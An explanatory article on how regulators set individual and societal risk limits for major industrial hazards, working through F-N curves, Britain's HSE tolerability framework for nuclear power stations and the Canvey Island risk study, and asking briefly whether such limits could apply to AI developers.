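# Individual and societal risk criteria for major industrial hazards, and their use for AI

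## How risk to one person and risk to many people are measured

Risk criteria are numerical limits on the likelihood that a dangerous activity will kill people. Regulators apply them to nuclear power stations, chemical works, fuel depots, dams and rocket launches, where the worst accidents are too rare and too destructive for anyone to learn safety by trial and error. Some criteria limit the risk to one person, usually the person most exposed. Others limit how often an accident may kill many people at once. Some researchers have proposed limits of the same form for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

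Engineers in the chemical industry took up this way of thinking in the early 1970s, when plants had grown so large that learning from mistakes was no longer defensible. *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (Jones, 1992) describes how the Flixborough disaster of June 1974, an explosion at an English chemical works, brought this specialist subject to public attention. Terms that a few large organisations had coined for their own use spread into newspapers and planning disputes, where people often misused them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers set up a working party to settle the definitions.

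The working party defines a hazard as a physical situation that could injure people or damage property or the environment, such as a tank of chlorine. Risk is the likelihood of a specified harmful event in a specified period or circumstance, and it depends on much more than the hazard itself. Ten tonnes of a toxic substance can produce a harmful cloud that reaches further than the cloud from one tonne, but neither amount poses a risk of injury if nobody is within range.

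Frequency is the number of events per unit of time, and for major accidents the unit is nearly always a year. It is not quite the same as probability. If accidents happen at random with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is also about 1 in 1,000. But if they happen once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 39%, not 50%. Industrial criteria mostly concern events so rare that the difference does not matter.

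### Risk to one person

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one specified person, so it depends heavily on which person is chosen. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a guide for the general public by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates this with hang-gliding. A national average risk of one in twenty million would be meaningless because hardly anyone goes hang-gliding. The useful figure is the risk to people who hang-glide.

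Assessors rarely calculate the risk to a real individual. They use a "hypothetical person" instead, such as the person most exposed to the hazard or someone who lives at a given point. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives several reasons, including that an employer could otherwise keep dismissing and replacing workers and claim that no single worker faced much risk. For land near chemical sites, Dutch and Flemish authorities calculate the risk to a person who is always at a given spot and has no protection, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009). The risk is then a property of the place, so planners can map it as contours.

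The calculation runs through every way in which the activity could kill that person. Haugen and Rausand, in *How to measure Risk?*, write it as a sum over types of accident:

individual risk = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is the yearly frequency of each type of accident, and p is the chance that an accident of that type kills someone at the chosen spot. Individual risk therefore combines hazard types, the different ways an activity can kill. A neighbour's individual risk is the total from fire, explosion and toxic gas, and a limit on individual risk applies to that total.

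Expected fatalities, also called potential loss of life, are the average number of deaths a year. Engineers calculate them by multiplying each accident's frequency by the number of people it kills and adding the results. When everyone in a group faces the same individual risk, expected fatalities also equal that risk times the size of the group.

### Why individual risk is not enough

*Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook from the Dutch technical university TU Delft, gives the example of a car whose technical faults kill with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. If it sells 10 million, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. The risk per car is the same in both cases, but a government could reasonably ignore the first and act on the second.

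Two sites with equal individual risk can also differ in whether people die separately or together. Imagine 100 workers who each face a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year. In one factory, they work at 100 separate machines, each of which could kill only its own operator. A fatal accident happens about once a century and kills one person. In another factory, all 100 work in one hall beside a boiler whose explosion would kill everyone. The explosion has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and kills 100 people. Both factories have the same individual risk and the same expected fatalities, 0.01 a year. Because an expected value doesn't distinguish many small accidents from a few large ones, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* recommends using a curve alongside it.

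Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. The Dutch call it group risk. Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, also use "societal risk" for a single number, frequency multiplied by deaths. In 1992, HSE broadened the term to cover all the harm that an accident does to society. In the narrower sense, societal risk does not show where the danger falls. Jones observes that people who live downwind of a chemical store are in more danger than people upwind, and only individual risk shows this difference. Regulators therefore often set limits on both individual and societal risk.

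### An F-N curve for an invented chemical site

The usual way to show societal risk is an F-N curve, which plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. At a hypothetical chemical site, for example, such an accident could be a fire, explosion or toxic release that kills neighbours.

| Accident | Frequency a year | Deaths | Expected fatalities a year | F at that number of deaths |
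|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank fire | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 1.11 in 1,000 |
| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Toxic release | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 0.002 | 1 in 100,000 |

Only the toxic release kills 200 people, so F(200) is its frequency, 1 in 100,000. F(20) includes both the explosion and the toxic release, because an accident that kills 200 people has killed at least 20. It is therefore 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in 100,000, or 1.1 in 10,000. All three accidents kill at least two people, so F(2) is the sum of all three frequencies, 1.11 in 1,000. The curve is flat between these points. For example, F(21) and F(150) are the same as F(200), because no accident on the list kills between 21 and 199 people. F is zero above 200 deaths.

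The result is a staircase that descends to the right, with one step for each accident. Some documents, including the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's, define F as the frequency of accidents that kill *more than* N people. Under that definition, the value at exactly 20 deaths would be 1 in 100,000, eleven times lower, but the staircase would have the same shape.

Expected fatalities for the whole site are 0.006 a year, a third from each hazard. This equals the area under the curve, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* points out. F is 0.00111 for the first 2 deaths, 0.00011 for the next 18 and 0.00001 for the last 180. Multiplying each frequency by its number of deaths gives 0.00222, 0.00198 and 0.0018, which add up to 0.006. Readers usually can't judge this area by eye from a published F-N graph, because analysts normally draw both axes on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the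 value by ten.

Each hazard type has a curve of its own, and the curve for the site is their sum at each N:

F(N) for the site = F(N) for fires + F(N) for explosions + F(N) for toxic releases

Analysts add the frequencies of the outcomes, not the numbers of deaths. A hazard type with many possible outcomes therefore adds many steps to the societal risk curve instead of one. For example, a toxic cloud might kill 200 people in one wind and five in another, and analysts include each outcome in the sum with its own frequency.

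The same three accidents also determine each person's individual risk, given where people live. Suppose 2,000 people live within reach of the toxic cloud, which drifts with the wind and kills a tenth of them. The nearest 400 are also within reach of the explosion, which kills one in twenty of those it reaches. The nearest 200 are within reach of the fire as well, which kills one in a hundred. If everyone is always at home, a person in the nearest group faces a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million from fire, 5 in a million from explosion and 1 in a million from toxic gas, a total of 16 in a million. The next 200 people each face 6 in a million, and the remaining 1,600 each face 1 in a million. Multiplying each risk by the number of people who face it and adding the results again gives 0.006 deaths a year.

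Which hazard matters most depends on the measure. The fire is the main danger to the nearest neighbours, and the toxic release accounts for a sixteenth of their risk. The three hazards contribute equally to expected fatalities. Only the toxic release contributes to the curve at 200 deaths.

### Limit lines and their slope

A limit line is a line on the F-N graph that an activity's curve should not cross. One way to find such a line is to look at the risks societies already tolerate. The designers of a petrochemical store on Tokyo Bay, where an earthquake could break tanks on soft ground, had to persuade a regulator that their design was safe enough. According to TU Delft, they plotted its risk beside that of other engineering works around the world, assuming that society had accepted the existing works.

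Most limit lines are straight on logarithmic axes, and the textbook gives their general form:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the allowed frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the slope of the line is -α. When the number of deaths is ten times higher, the allowed frequency is ten times lower at a slope of -1 and a hundred times lower at a slope of -2. The British line for chemical sites has a slope of -1, and the Dutch line has a slope of -2. The comparison below shows how much this difference matters, using the invented site and two invented lines that both allow accidents killing two or more people twice in 1,000 years.

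| Deaths (N or more) | The site | Line with slope -1 | Line with slope -2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 10 million |

The site passes comfortably at a slope of -1. At a slope of -2, it exceeds the criterion line by a factor of 5.5 at 20 deaths and a factor of 50 at 200 deaths, so its owner would have to take drastic measures against the toxic release.

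TU Delft calls a slope of -1 "risk neutral" and a slope of -2 "risk averse". The usual argument for the steeper slope is that the public minds one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. HSE's partial explanation in 1992 was that a large accident has other consequences and raises questions of responsibility and public accountability that scattered deaths do not. Whether a regulator should write that aversion into a limit is a matter of judgement.

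The term "neutral" can mislead, because a limit line does not cap expected fatalities. If the site's three accidents were replaced by a single one that kills 200 people and has a frequency of 1 in 40,000 a year, expected fatalities would fall from 0.006 to 0.005 a year. But the site would now fail at a slope of -1, because the limit at 200 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year.

The slope of a line also determines whether it limits expected fatalities. If an activity's curve lay exactly along a line of slope -1, from one death up to 1,000, its expected fatalities would be about 7.5 times C. If its worst accident could kill a million people, the figure would be about 14 times C, and it would keep rising slowly as the worst case grew. With a slope of -2, expected fatalities can never exceed about 1.6 times C. A regulator who prefers a slope of -1 can limit expected fatalities by adding a cut-off, a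 number of deaths above which the line allows no accidents.

### What the addition requires

The published British criteria are maximums for all the hazards of a facility together, so comparing a single scenario with them is meaningless. Nicholls and Smith complain that engineers often forget this. Suppose a site has ten different possible accidents, each of which would kill 20 people and has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Each accident alone is under the invented line of slope -1, but their combined frequency is 1 in 1,000 a year, five times the line's limit. One remedy that Nicholls and Smith describe is to assume that ten scenarios contribute and tighten the target for each one accordingly.

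Adding the frequencies of different hazards makes sense only if their harm is measured in the same unit. Deaths work well because fire, blast and gas all cause them, though deaths differ in how many years of life are lost. HSE estimated in 1992 that a fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years and a fatal accident by about 35, and suggested 15/35, or 0.43, as one possible weight for the cancer deaths. Analysts can also measure harm in other units, and the Delft textbook mentions money and the area of damaged wetland. They cannot put deaths and hectares on one curve unless somebody first sets a rate for converting one into the other.

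The frequencies must also refer to a common period, which is harder when the danger changes with the hour or the season. *Societal Risk Assessment* (2011) deals with military explosives stores, where both the possible explosions and the people nearby vary over time. It divides time into non-overlapping periods in which nothing relevant changes, then lists the possible explosions in each. If the invented site had a school that was full for a fifth of the year's hours, the toxic release would be counted as two events, one with the children present at 1 in 500,000 a year and one without them at 4 in 500,000 a year, each with its own number of deaths.

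Whether a site meets a societal risk criterion can also depend on what is counted as one activity. In 2001, HSE counted all the chemical manufacturing and storage units that one company controls in one location as one activity, and it treated a cross-country pipeline as one activity too. If two copies of the invented site stand side by side under different owners, each passes at a slope of -1. If both are counted as one activity, F(20) is 2.2 in 10,000, which is over the line, although the danger to the neighbourhood is the same. Planners meet the same difficulty when they judge new buildings near a hazardous site. The HSA's *Amendments to Guidance on Technical Land-use Planning* (2026), a proposal from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, warns that several adjacent developments may make societal risk unacceptable even where each would be acceptable alone. Countries also differ on whether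 to count a site's own workers in the curve or only the public.

Linked events are easy to count twice. Suppose every explosion on the invented site begins as a tank fire. One fire in ten then ends in an explosion, and listing fires and explosions as separate accidents counts those fires twice. The correct list separates fires that don't cause an explosion (9 in 10,000 a year, with 2 deaths each) from fires that do (1 in 10,000 a year, with 22 deaths each). This lowers F(2) from 1.11 to 1.01 in 1,000 a year. Expected fatalities stay at 0.006 a year, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked.

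A shared cause can make the curve understate the risk, which is more dangerous than overstating it. If an earthquake could set off all three accidents at once, it might kill 222 people, but the sum of three separate curves includes no accident that kills more than 200. The analyst therefore has to list mutually exclusive outcomes before adding their frequencies.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

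According to the Delft textbook, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 3,000 people and severely injured more than 200,000. An F-N curve would count only the deaths. Leaving out injuries matters little if they rise and fall with deaths, as they may roughly do among accidents of one type. It matters more when the curve combines hazards that kill with hazards that mostly maim or sicken.

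Risk to land and wildlife is measured less well. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found that analysts discussed environmental damage only in words, and proposed grading accidents by the size of the area they affect. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life and economic damage* summarises about 25 ways to quantify risk, most of which cover deaths or financial losses.

In its 1992 guide, HSE tried to set out what a complete measure of risk would contain. Its example was Chernobyl, where the losses included electricity production, ordinary life in the district and much public confidence far beyond it. HSE sorted such losses into human, monetary and political costs. It called a cost multiplied by its probability a "detriment", and suggested that in principle one could add up the detriments of every possible accident. It also admitted that the sum would raise many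 questions, since somebody would have to put a price on lives and on political shock. Deaths remain the common unit largely because people can count them and agree on the count.

How do such limits bound the total risk of an activity that can kill through several types of hazard? Could an AI developer adopt them, when its models might help one person make a biological weapon and another attack a hospital's computers?

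## The limits set for British nuclear power stations

HSE published limits on the risk from nuclear power stations because a public inquiry recommended it. Sir Frank Layfield led the inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor that the electricity industry wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. His 1986 report called for HSE to set out the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. He argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people did not yet have enough information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation.

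HSE recalled that many experts had thought risk estimates were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp, and that some had believed public discussion would only provoke objections. HSE published the first version of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in February 1988 and invited comments. Michael Barnes QC then examined it at the inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, and HSE revised it in 1992 to take account of his findings. In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the HSE official Holmes credits the document with moving on from the premise that things are either safe or not safe. Regulators and companies outside nuclear power also came to accept its approach.

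### Three zones of risk

In HSE's usage, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for its benefits, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is.

Two lines divide risks into three zones. Above the upper line a risk is intolerable, and no ordinary circumstances can justify it. An employer must reduce the risk below that line even if the expense puts it out of business. Below the lower line a risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for improvements as long as the risk stays that low. Between the lines a risk is tolerable only if the employer has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

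ALARP is shorthand for employers' legal duty, under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Holmes explains that British courts compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The comparison favours safety, because an employer may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The higher the risk, the more the employer must spend in proportion to it. A marginal reduction in risk can justify considerable effort just below the upper line, but may not justify any spending near the lower line.

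The amount an owner must spend on safety depends on how large a disproportion counts as gross. Suppose that new equipment would prevent the tank fire at the invented chemical site for 40 years. The fire causes 0.002 expected deaths a year, so the equipment would avert 0.08 deaths. In 1992, HSE took £660,000, the Department of Transport's value for preventing one road death, as the minimum value of a life lost in an individual accident. The equipment's benefit is then £52,800. If costs only had to be proportionate, the owner could refuse equipment that cost more than £52,800. If gross disproportion meant a factor of ten, the owner would have to spend up to £528,000.

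HSE described gross disproportion as a multiplier of this kind, which rises with the level of risk, but it gave no value for it. The courts had never defined one. Neither the regulator nor industry had asked them to, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. HSE thought the lack of a value seldom mattered in practice, since the cost of safety tends to rise in jumps. A second emergency pump might greatly reduce a risk, while a third would add to the cost but reduce the risk little further. HSE admitted that where costs rise smoothly, an employer cannot tell from the rule when to stop spending.

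The site's toxic release has the same expected fatalities, so the same calculation gives £52,800 as the value of preventing it, even though it would kill 200 people at once. HSE suggested using higher values for some kinds of risk, including those with a societal dimension, but had not yet worked out how much higher.

### Where the individual limits come from

HSE based its limits on the risks that people in Britain already ran, rather than on a theory of what risks people ought to bear.

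For workers, the upper line is a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year. According to HSE, this was the most that any substantial group of workers in British industry ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced more. Most nuclear workers faced much less. Radiation mainly kills through cancers that appear decades later, so HSE averaged the eventual risk over the years of exposure. It estimated that each millisievert (mSv) of radiation carried a 5 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer. Workers at nuclear installations received 1 to 5 mSv a year on average, a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000 a year.

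HSE set the maximum risk for a member of the public ten times lower than for workers, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any single large plant, nuclear or otherwise. Workers know about the risks and have some choice about taking them, whereas neighbours have no choice and some are especially susceptible to radiation. These are reasons for a lower limit, but they do not explain why it should be ten times lower. HSE supported the figure by comparing it with the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, which was also 1 in 10,000. Because the limit applies to each plant separately, someone who lives between two plants could face twice that risk without either operator breaching the limit.

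Barnes proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk to any member of the public from a plant such as the one at Hinkley Point. HSE replied that he had in effect said what would make one proposed station acceptable to him, not set a maximum for every industrial plant in the country. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the general maximum and relied on ALARP to bring most plants well below it. It adopted 1 in 100,000 as a "benchmark" that new nuclear stations should generally meet but old ones need not. HSE said it chose this level because a new station could broadly achieve it and assessors could measure it. The benchmark therefore reflects what was technically achievable by 1992 as much as what the public would tolerate.

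Barnes also suggested limiting the average risk to a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE thought this useful for managers but unsuitable as a standard, because an operator could change the average by counting temporary staff or people who never work with radiation.

The lower line, below which a risk is broadly acceptable, is 1 in a million a year for both workers and the public, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. On HSE's figures, a man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year from any cause, so an extra 1 in a million raises his risk by about a tenth of one per cent. HSE argued that people do not change their ordinary behaviour because of such a risk, provided they get some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions, but it did not call the risk negligible.

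At the invented chemical site, the nearest neighbours face a risk of 16 in a million a year. This is about a sixth of the maximum for the public, but above the benchmark for a new nuclear station. The owner must still show that the risk is ALARP. Since the limit applies to the total risk, the owner may choose which hazard to reduce. Preventing the fire would lower the neighbours' risk to 6 in a million, while preventing the toxic release would lower it only to 15 in a million.

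### Adding routine exposure and accidents

A nuclear station can harm its neighbours through direct radiation from the plant, routine discharges to air and water, and accidents. Routine exposure happens every year, while an accident may never happen, but HSE could add the two risks because it expressed both as a yearly chance of death, usually from cancer. At a risk of death of 5 in 100,000 per millisievert, somebody who receives 0.02 mSv every year from discharges runs a risk of 1 in a million a year. An accident expected once in 5,000 years that would give the same person 100 mSv adds another 1 in a million a year.

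Accidents of every size add to the total risk, so in 1992 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the part of HSE that licensed reactors, limited the combined frequency of all accidents within each band of dose. Its successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still uses the same figures. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) add up the risk for a facility that only just meets these limits. The last column below reproduces that sum, using the highest dose in each band and assuming that anyone who receives more than 1,000 mSv dies.

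| Dose to a person off the site | Maximum frequency of all such accidents | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | 1 a year | 5 in 100,000 |
| 1–10 mSv | 1 in 10 years | 5 in 100,000 |
| 10–100 mSv | 1 in 100 years | 5 in 100,000 |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 years | 5 in 100,000 |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 years | 10 in 100,000 |
| All accidents | | 30 in 100,000 |

The total is three times HSE's maximum for the public, but the wind carries a release towards any one house only some of the time. Once ONR allows for wind and weather, the risk to somebody just outside the fence falls to about 2 in 100,000 a year. ONR also limits the frequency of any single sequence of faults to a tenth of the frequency for its band, which is similar to the remedy Nicholls and Smith describe.

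In 1992, HSE combined the risks from routine exposure and accidents for a station that met the inspectorate's principles. Routine operation gave people in the vicinity an average risk of no more than 1 in a million a year. Earlier calculations had put the risk from accidents of all sizes at about 1 in a million for the hypothetical person in the most exposed position. Simply adding the two gives 2 in a million. HSE then considered factors that would raise or lower this figure. It is raised by causes of accidents that are very hard to predict. It is lowered because nobody spends all their time in the most exposed position and because emergency measures would protect many people.

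HSE concluded that most people living near a nuclear power station would face a risk at or near 1 in a million. Some might face a risk near 1 in 100,000, the benchmark HSE had just adopted, and a handful could be slightly above it. HSE was prepared to accept those few exceptions, but nobody would come close to the maximum of 1 in 10,000.

### Allowing for human error

The accident frequencies come from quantitative risk analysis, in which engineers trace how one failure could lead to another. In HSE's simplified example, the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives a frequency of about once in 10 million years for both failing together. This calculation is valid only if nothing can disable both systems at once.

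People can disable a plant's safety systems. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread their instruments and suspended the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff removed one safety device after another to carry out an experiment. HSE wrote that analysts had reasonable data on slips and lapses, but that cases in which staff misunderstood the state of the whole plant were too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency reliably for a particular design.

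In 1988, HSE estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release through plant failure at about 1 in a million a year. It judged that good design could keep human error and similar influences from raising the chance of a large release by as much as a factor of ten, so it placed the true figure between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year. By 1992, modern analyses included many of the human factors, and HSE put the chance of a large release at "significantly lower than 1 in 100,000" a year.

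The factor of ten is an expert judgement, and some of HSE's arguments for it are stronger than others. HSE argued that safety systems built for foreseen failures will also catch some unforeseen ones, which seems right for errors that leave those systems working. It also reasoned that errors with hardly any record must be infrequent, and used this to put an upper bound on their contribution. But a short record can't show whether an error happens once in 10,000 reactor-years or once in a million. HSE conceded that nobody could be completely certain that analysts had considered everything, and it named deliberate interference as one thing they might have missed.

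HSE was stricter about software. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs to a complex program, so HSE considered one failure in 10,000 demands the best reliability anyone could justifiably claim. In modern British reactors, the inspectorate insisted on a simpler, hard-wired backup for any computer that had to shut the reactor down.

### One plant or the whole programme

HSE also had to decide how much risk of a major disaster society should tolerate. It had no agreed way to value everything people would lose in such a disaster, so it chose one accident as a reference point and compared it with other dangers.

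The reference accident leads to between 100 and 1,000 deaths, immediate or eventual. HSE used a range partly because the weather alone could greatly change the number of deaths. Its calculations also gave similar chances of 100 deaths and of 1,000, and substantially lower chances of much higher numbers. A reactor's F-N curve would therefore be fairly flat between 100 and 1,000 deaths and then fall.

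HSE used the Thames Barrier as a comparison, whose designers had to keep the chance of a flood overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. It also used its own studies of the fuel and chemical installations at Canvey Island, where the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year after improvements. HSE inferred that society would tolerate a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 a year for a major disaster that was hard to avoid, and would want 1 in 5,000 if possible. Since Britain could choose whether to build reactors, the public might reasonably demand a lower risk from them. A nuclear accident could also make land and buildings unusable for a long time. But most of its victims would die of cancer years later, rather than in a fire or a flood.

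In 1988, HSE concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. Because this limit applies to the whole programme, adding reactors lowers the accident frequency allowed for each one. If the limit were divided equally, each reactor would be allowed one such accident in 200,000 years in a programme of 20 reactors, and one in 500,000 years in a programme of 50.

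The 1992 text dropped the programme limit, although HSE still accepted the reasoning behind it. Any reactor in a programme could be the source of a major accident, so the risk that mattered was "the greater risk attaching to the whole family of plants". HSE wrote that there was clearly some maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but it could not say what the number was because it did not know how risky future designs would be. The government would also have to decide on new stations one at a time, and competing companies might propose them. Whoever judged the combined risk would have to weigh it against the benefits of nuclear power. HSE therefore applied a limit to the risk of a major accident at each plant.

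These reasons explain why a programme limit is hard to administer, but they do not show that the combined risk is unimportant. If the limit applies only to each plant, the combined risk can grow with every plant that opens.

HSE's estimates had also become less favourable. In 1988, it thought 20 modern reactors might be about a tenth as likely as Canvey Island to cause an accident of comparable size, but its calculations took little account of human error. In 1992, after including human error as far as practicable, it thought a programme of 20 to 50 reactors would be about as likely as Canvey Island to kill hundreds of people. If that chance was 1 in 5,000 a year, it would have been twice the 1988 limit.

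Neither version applied a programme limit to existing reactors. Britain had about 35 in 1992, and an accident at some French reactors could also have affected southern England. HSE treated the risk from these reactors as one the country already accepted, subject to continuing safety reviews.

### What the nuclear regulator applies now

ONR keeps the three zones. It calls the upper line the "basic safety level" and the lower line the "basic safety objective", and turns both into targets for its inspectors to use. New facilities should meet the basic safety level. Below the objective, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, but the operator still has a duty to reduce risk. Some of the upper figures for routine exposure are also legal limits on radiation dose, but ONR tells its inspectors that the figures for accidents are not legal limits.

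For workers, ONR divides HSE's maximum risk of 1 in 1,000 between routine exposure and accidents. The legal dose limit of 20 mSv a year corresponds to a risk of 8 in 10,000, because ONR uses a slightly lower cancer risk for workers than for the general population. This leaves 2 in 10,000, of which ONR allows 1 in 10,000 for accidents. An operator with low routine doses may argue for a different split.

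For the public, however, the limits for routine exposure and accidents add up to more than HSE's maximum. The legal dose limit of 1 mSv a year corresponds to a risk of 5 in 100,000, and ONR allows another 1 in 10,000 for accidents at all the facilities on a site. The total is 1.5 in 10,000, compared with HSE's maximum of 1 in 10,000. ONR accepts this because it thinks it very unlikely that both risks would reach their upper levels at the same site.

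For societal risk, ONR limits the chance that accidents at one site cause 100 or more deaths. The basic safety level is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the objective is 1 in 10 million. The basic safety level matches Barnes's conclusion that an event with one hundred to several hundred deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. Analysts count both immediate and eventual deaths, but only those in the UK over the first 100 years.

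This limit is a single point on the F-N graph, so it is no stricter for an accident with 100,000 deaths than for one with 100. It also applies to each site separately, so ten sites that only just met the basic safety level would together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, which is HSE's entire 1988 allowance for a programme. If the invented chemical site were nuclear, its toxic release would put it exactly on the basic safety level.

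In July 2026, ONR began consulting on new principles. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR, 2026), restates HSE's individual limits and keeps the societal figures. It renames the lower line the "regulatory focus level", to make clear that it guides inspectors and is not a target for operators. The draft also proposes to raise some of the lower figures. The one for routine doses to people off the site would go from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. At 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert, the new figure corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million, five times the level that the draft gives as the top of the broadly acceptable zone. ONR defends the new figure as a proportionate guide to where inspectors should spend their time, given how accurately anyone can measure such small doses.

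The framework may change further. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* named risk aversion as one cause of high costs and delays. NEI Magazine reported that the taskforce wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national standard for tolerable risk. The taskforce also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate". *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, traces this idea to a judgment that called the older test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. With such a change, the amount that the owner of the invented site must spend to prevent the fire could fall from several times £52,800 to something closer to that sum.

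The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). ONR intends to update its risk framework after a government panel of experts on tolerability has reported. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that departments were more than 90 days late in clarifying some definitions of risk.

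## Canvey Island and the British limit for chemical sites

HSE based its societal risk limit for chemical sites on a single place, Canvey Island in the Thames Estuary. About 33,000 people lived on the island in 1978, close to refineries, fuel tanks and a gas terminal. HSE twice estimated the combined risk from these plants, and ministers let the plants stay on condition that their owners made them safer. HSE then used the remaining risk as the starting point for a general limit.

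The first study arose from a planning dispute. Two companies, Occidental and United Refineries, had permission to build oil refineries on the island, and a public inquiry in 1975 considered whether to withdraw United's. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of debates in Parliament, the inspector recommended withdrawing it, and an assessor at the inquiry suggested studying all the risks in the area together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one plant would set off another. Ministers postponed their decision and asked for that study. Its terms of reference were to determine the "overall risks" from interactions between existing or proposed plants (Hansard, 1978).

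The Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority did most of the work on the inquiry, and HSE published the report in June 1978. According to Hansard, the Employment Secretary told Parliament that the inquiry was the first of its kind in Britain and probably in the world.

### Adding up the plants

HSE's deputy director general, Dunster, summarised the results two years later in *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk*. The plants included a natural gas terminal, several oil refineries, a factory that filled bottles with liquefied petroleum gas, a chemical store and a fertiliser works. The team also examined the movement of dangerous substances by road, rail, pipeline and ship. It identified large releases of ammonia, hydrofluoric acid, liquefied gases and flammable liquids as the main dangers and combined the risks of death from all of them.

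The table gives Dunster's figures, in chances in a million a year.

| | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual nearby, existing plants | 530 | 130 |
| Death of an individual nearby, existing and proposed plants | 920 | 140 |
| Accident with more than 1,500 deaths, existing plants | 1,700 | 300 |
| Accident with more than 1,500 deaths, existing and proposed plants | 2,910 | 400 |

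HSE had told the team to err on the side of pessimism. Dunster thought it hard to argue that the team had overstated either the frequencies or the number of deaths by more than a factor of ten. The chance of more than 1,500 deaths after improvements might therefore have been anywhere from 30 to 300 in a million a year.

None of the companies had looked systematically for the few accidents that could kill people outside their fences. The team did, and found many ways to reduce the risk. British Gas agreed to empty a pipeline that carried liquefied petroleum gas. The team also recommended larger containment walls around two tank farms, strict observance of an 8-knot speed limit for ships, and water sprays to dilute any hydrogen fluoride that escaped from the refineries. Companies could make these improvements or show that another method was equally safe. HSE had "serious doubts" about the large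 stocks of liquefied gas at the British Gas terminal, which accounted for about a third of the total risk from existing plants, and opened talks about reducing them.

HSE concluded that with these improvements the existing plants could continue and the new refineries could go ahead. Sir Bernard Braine, the island's MP, welcomed the improvements but called the conclusion about the refineries "lunatic". He could not see why people who had just learned how much danger they were in should accept two new hazards. The two sides used different baselines. With both the improvements and the new refineries, the chance of more than 1,500 deaths would fall from its 1978 level of 1,700 in a million to 400 in a million, but it would be a third higher than with the improvements alone.

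Braine also objected to averaging the risk over an area nine miles long. He thought families next to the gas terminal might face ten times the risk of the area as a whole. Guy Barnett, the minister who replied, said the team had assessed five separate districts on the island, all fairly close to its three installations. But even the individual risk in Dunster's table, 130 in a million after improvements, is above HSE's later maximum for the public of 100 in a million (1 in 10,000), although that maximum applies to each plant separately.

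### Why ministers let the plants stay

In 2001, HSE wrote that ministers had deemed the risk at Canvey "just tolerable" after improvements, but did not give their reasons. Statements to Parliament in 1978 give some idea of what they considered. The Employment Secretary mentioned the plants' large share of Britain's oil, gas and petrochemical industries, their connection with North Sea oil and the jobs they provided. Barnett passed on HSE's view that none of the existing plants needed to close if the talks with their owners went well. Neither minister named a frequency of deaths that would have been too high.

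The judgement also took longer than HSE's brief account suggests. Ministers were still re-examining Canvey in April 1979 (Hansard, 1979), and in May 1981 HSE was preparing evidence on the gas terminal for another public inquiry (Hansard, 1981).

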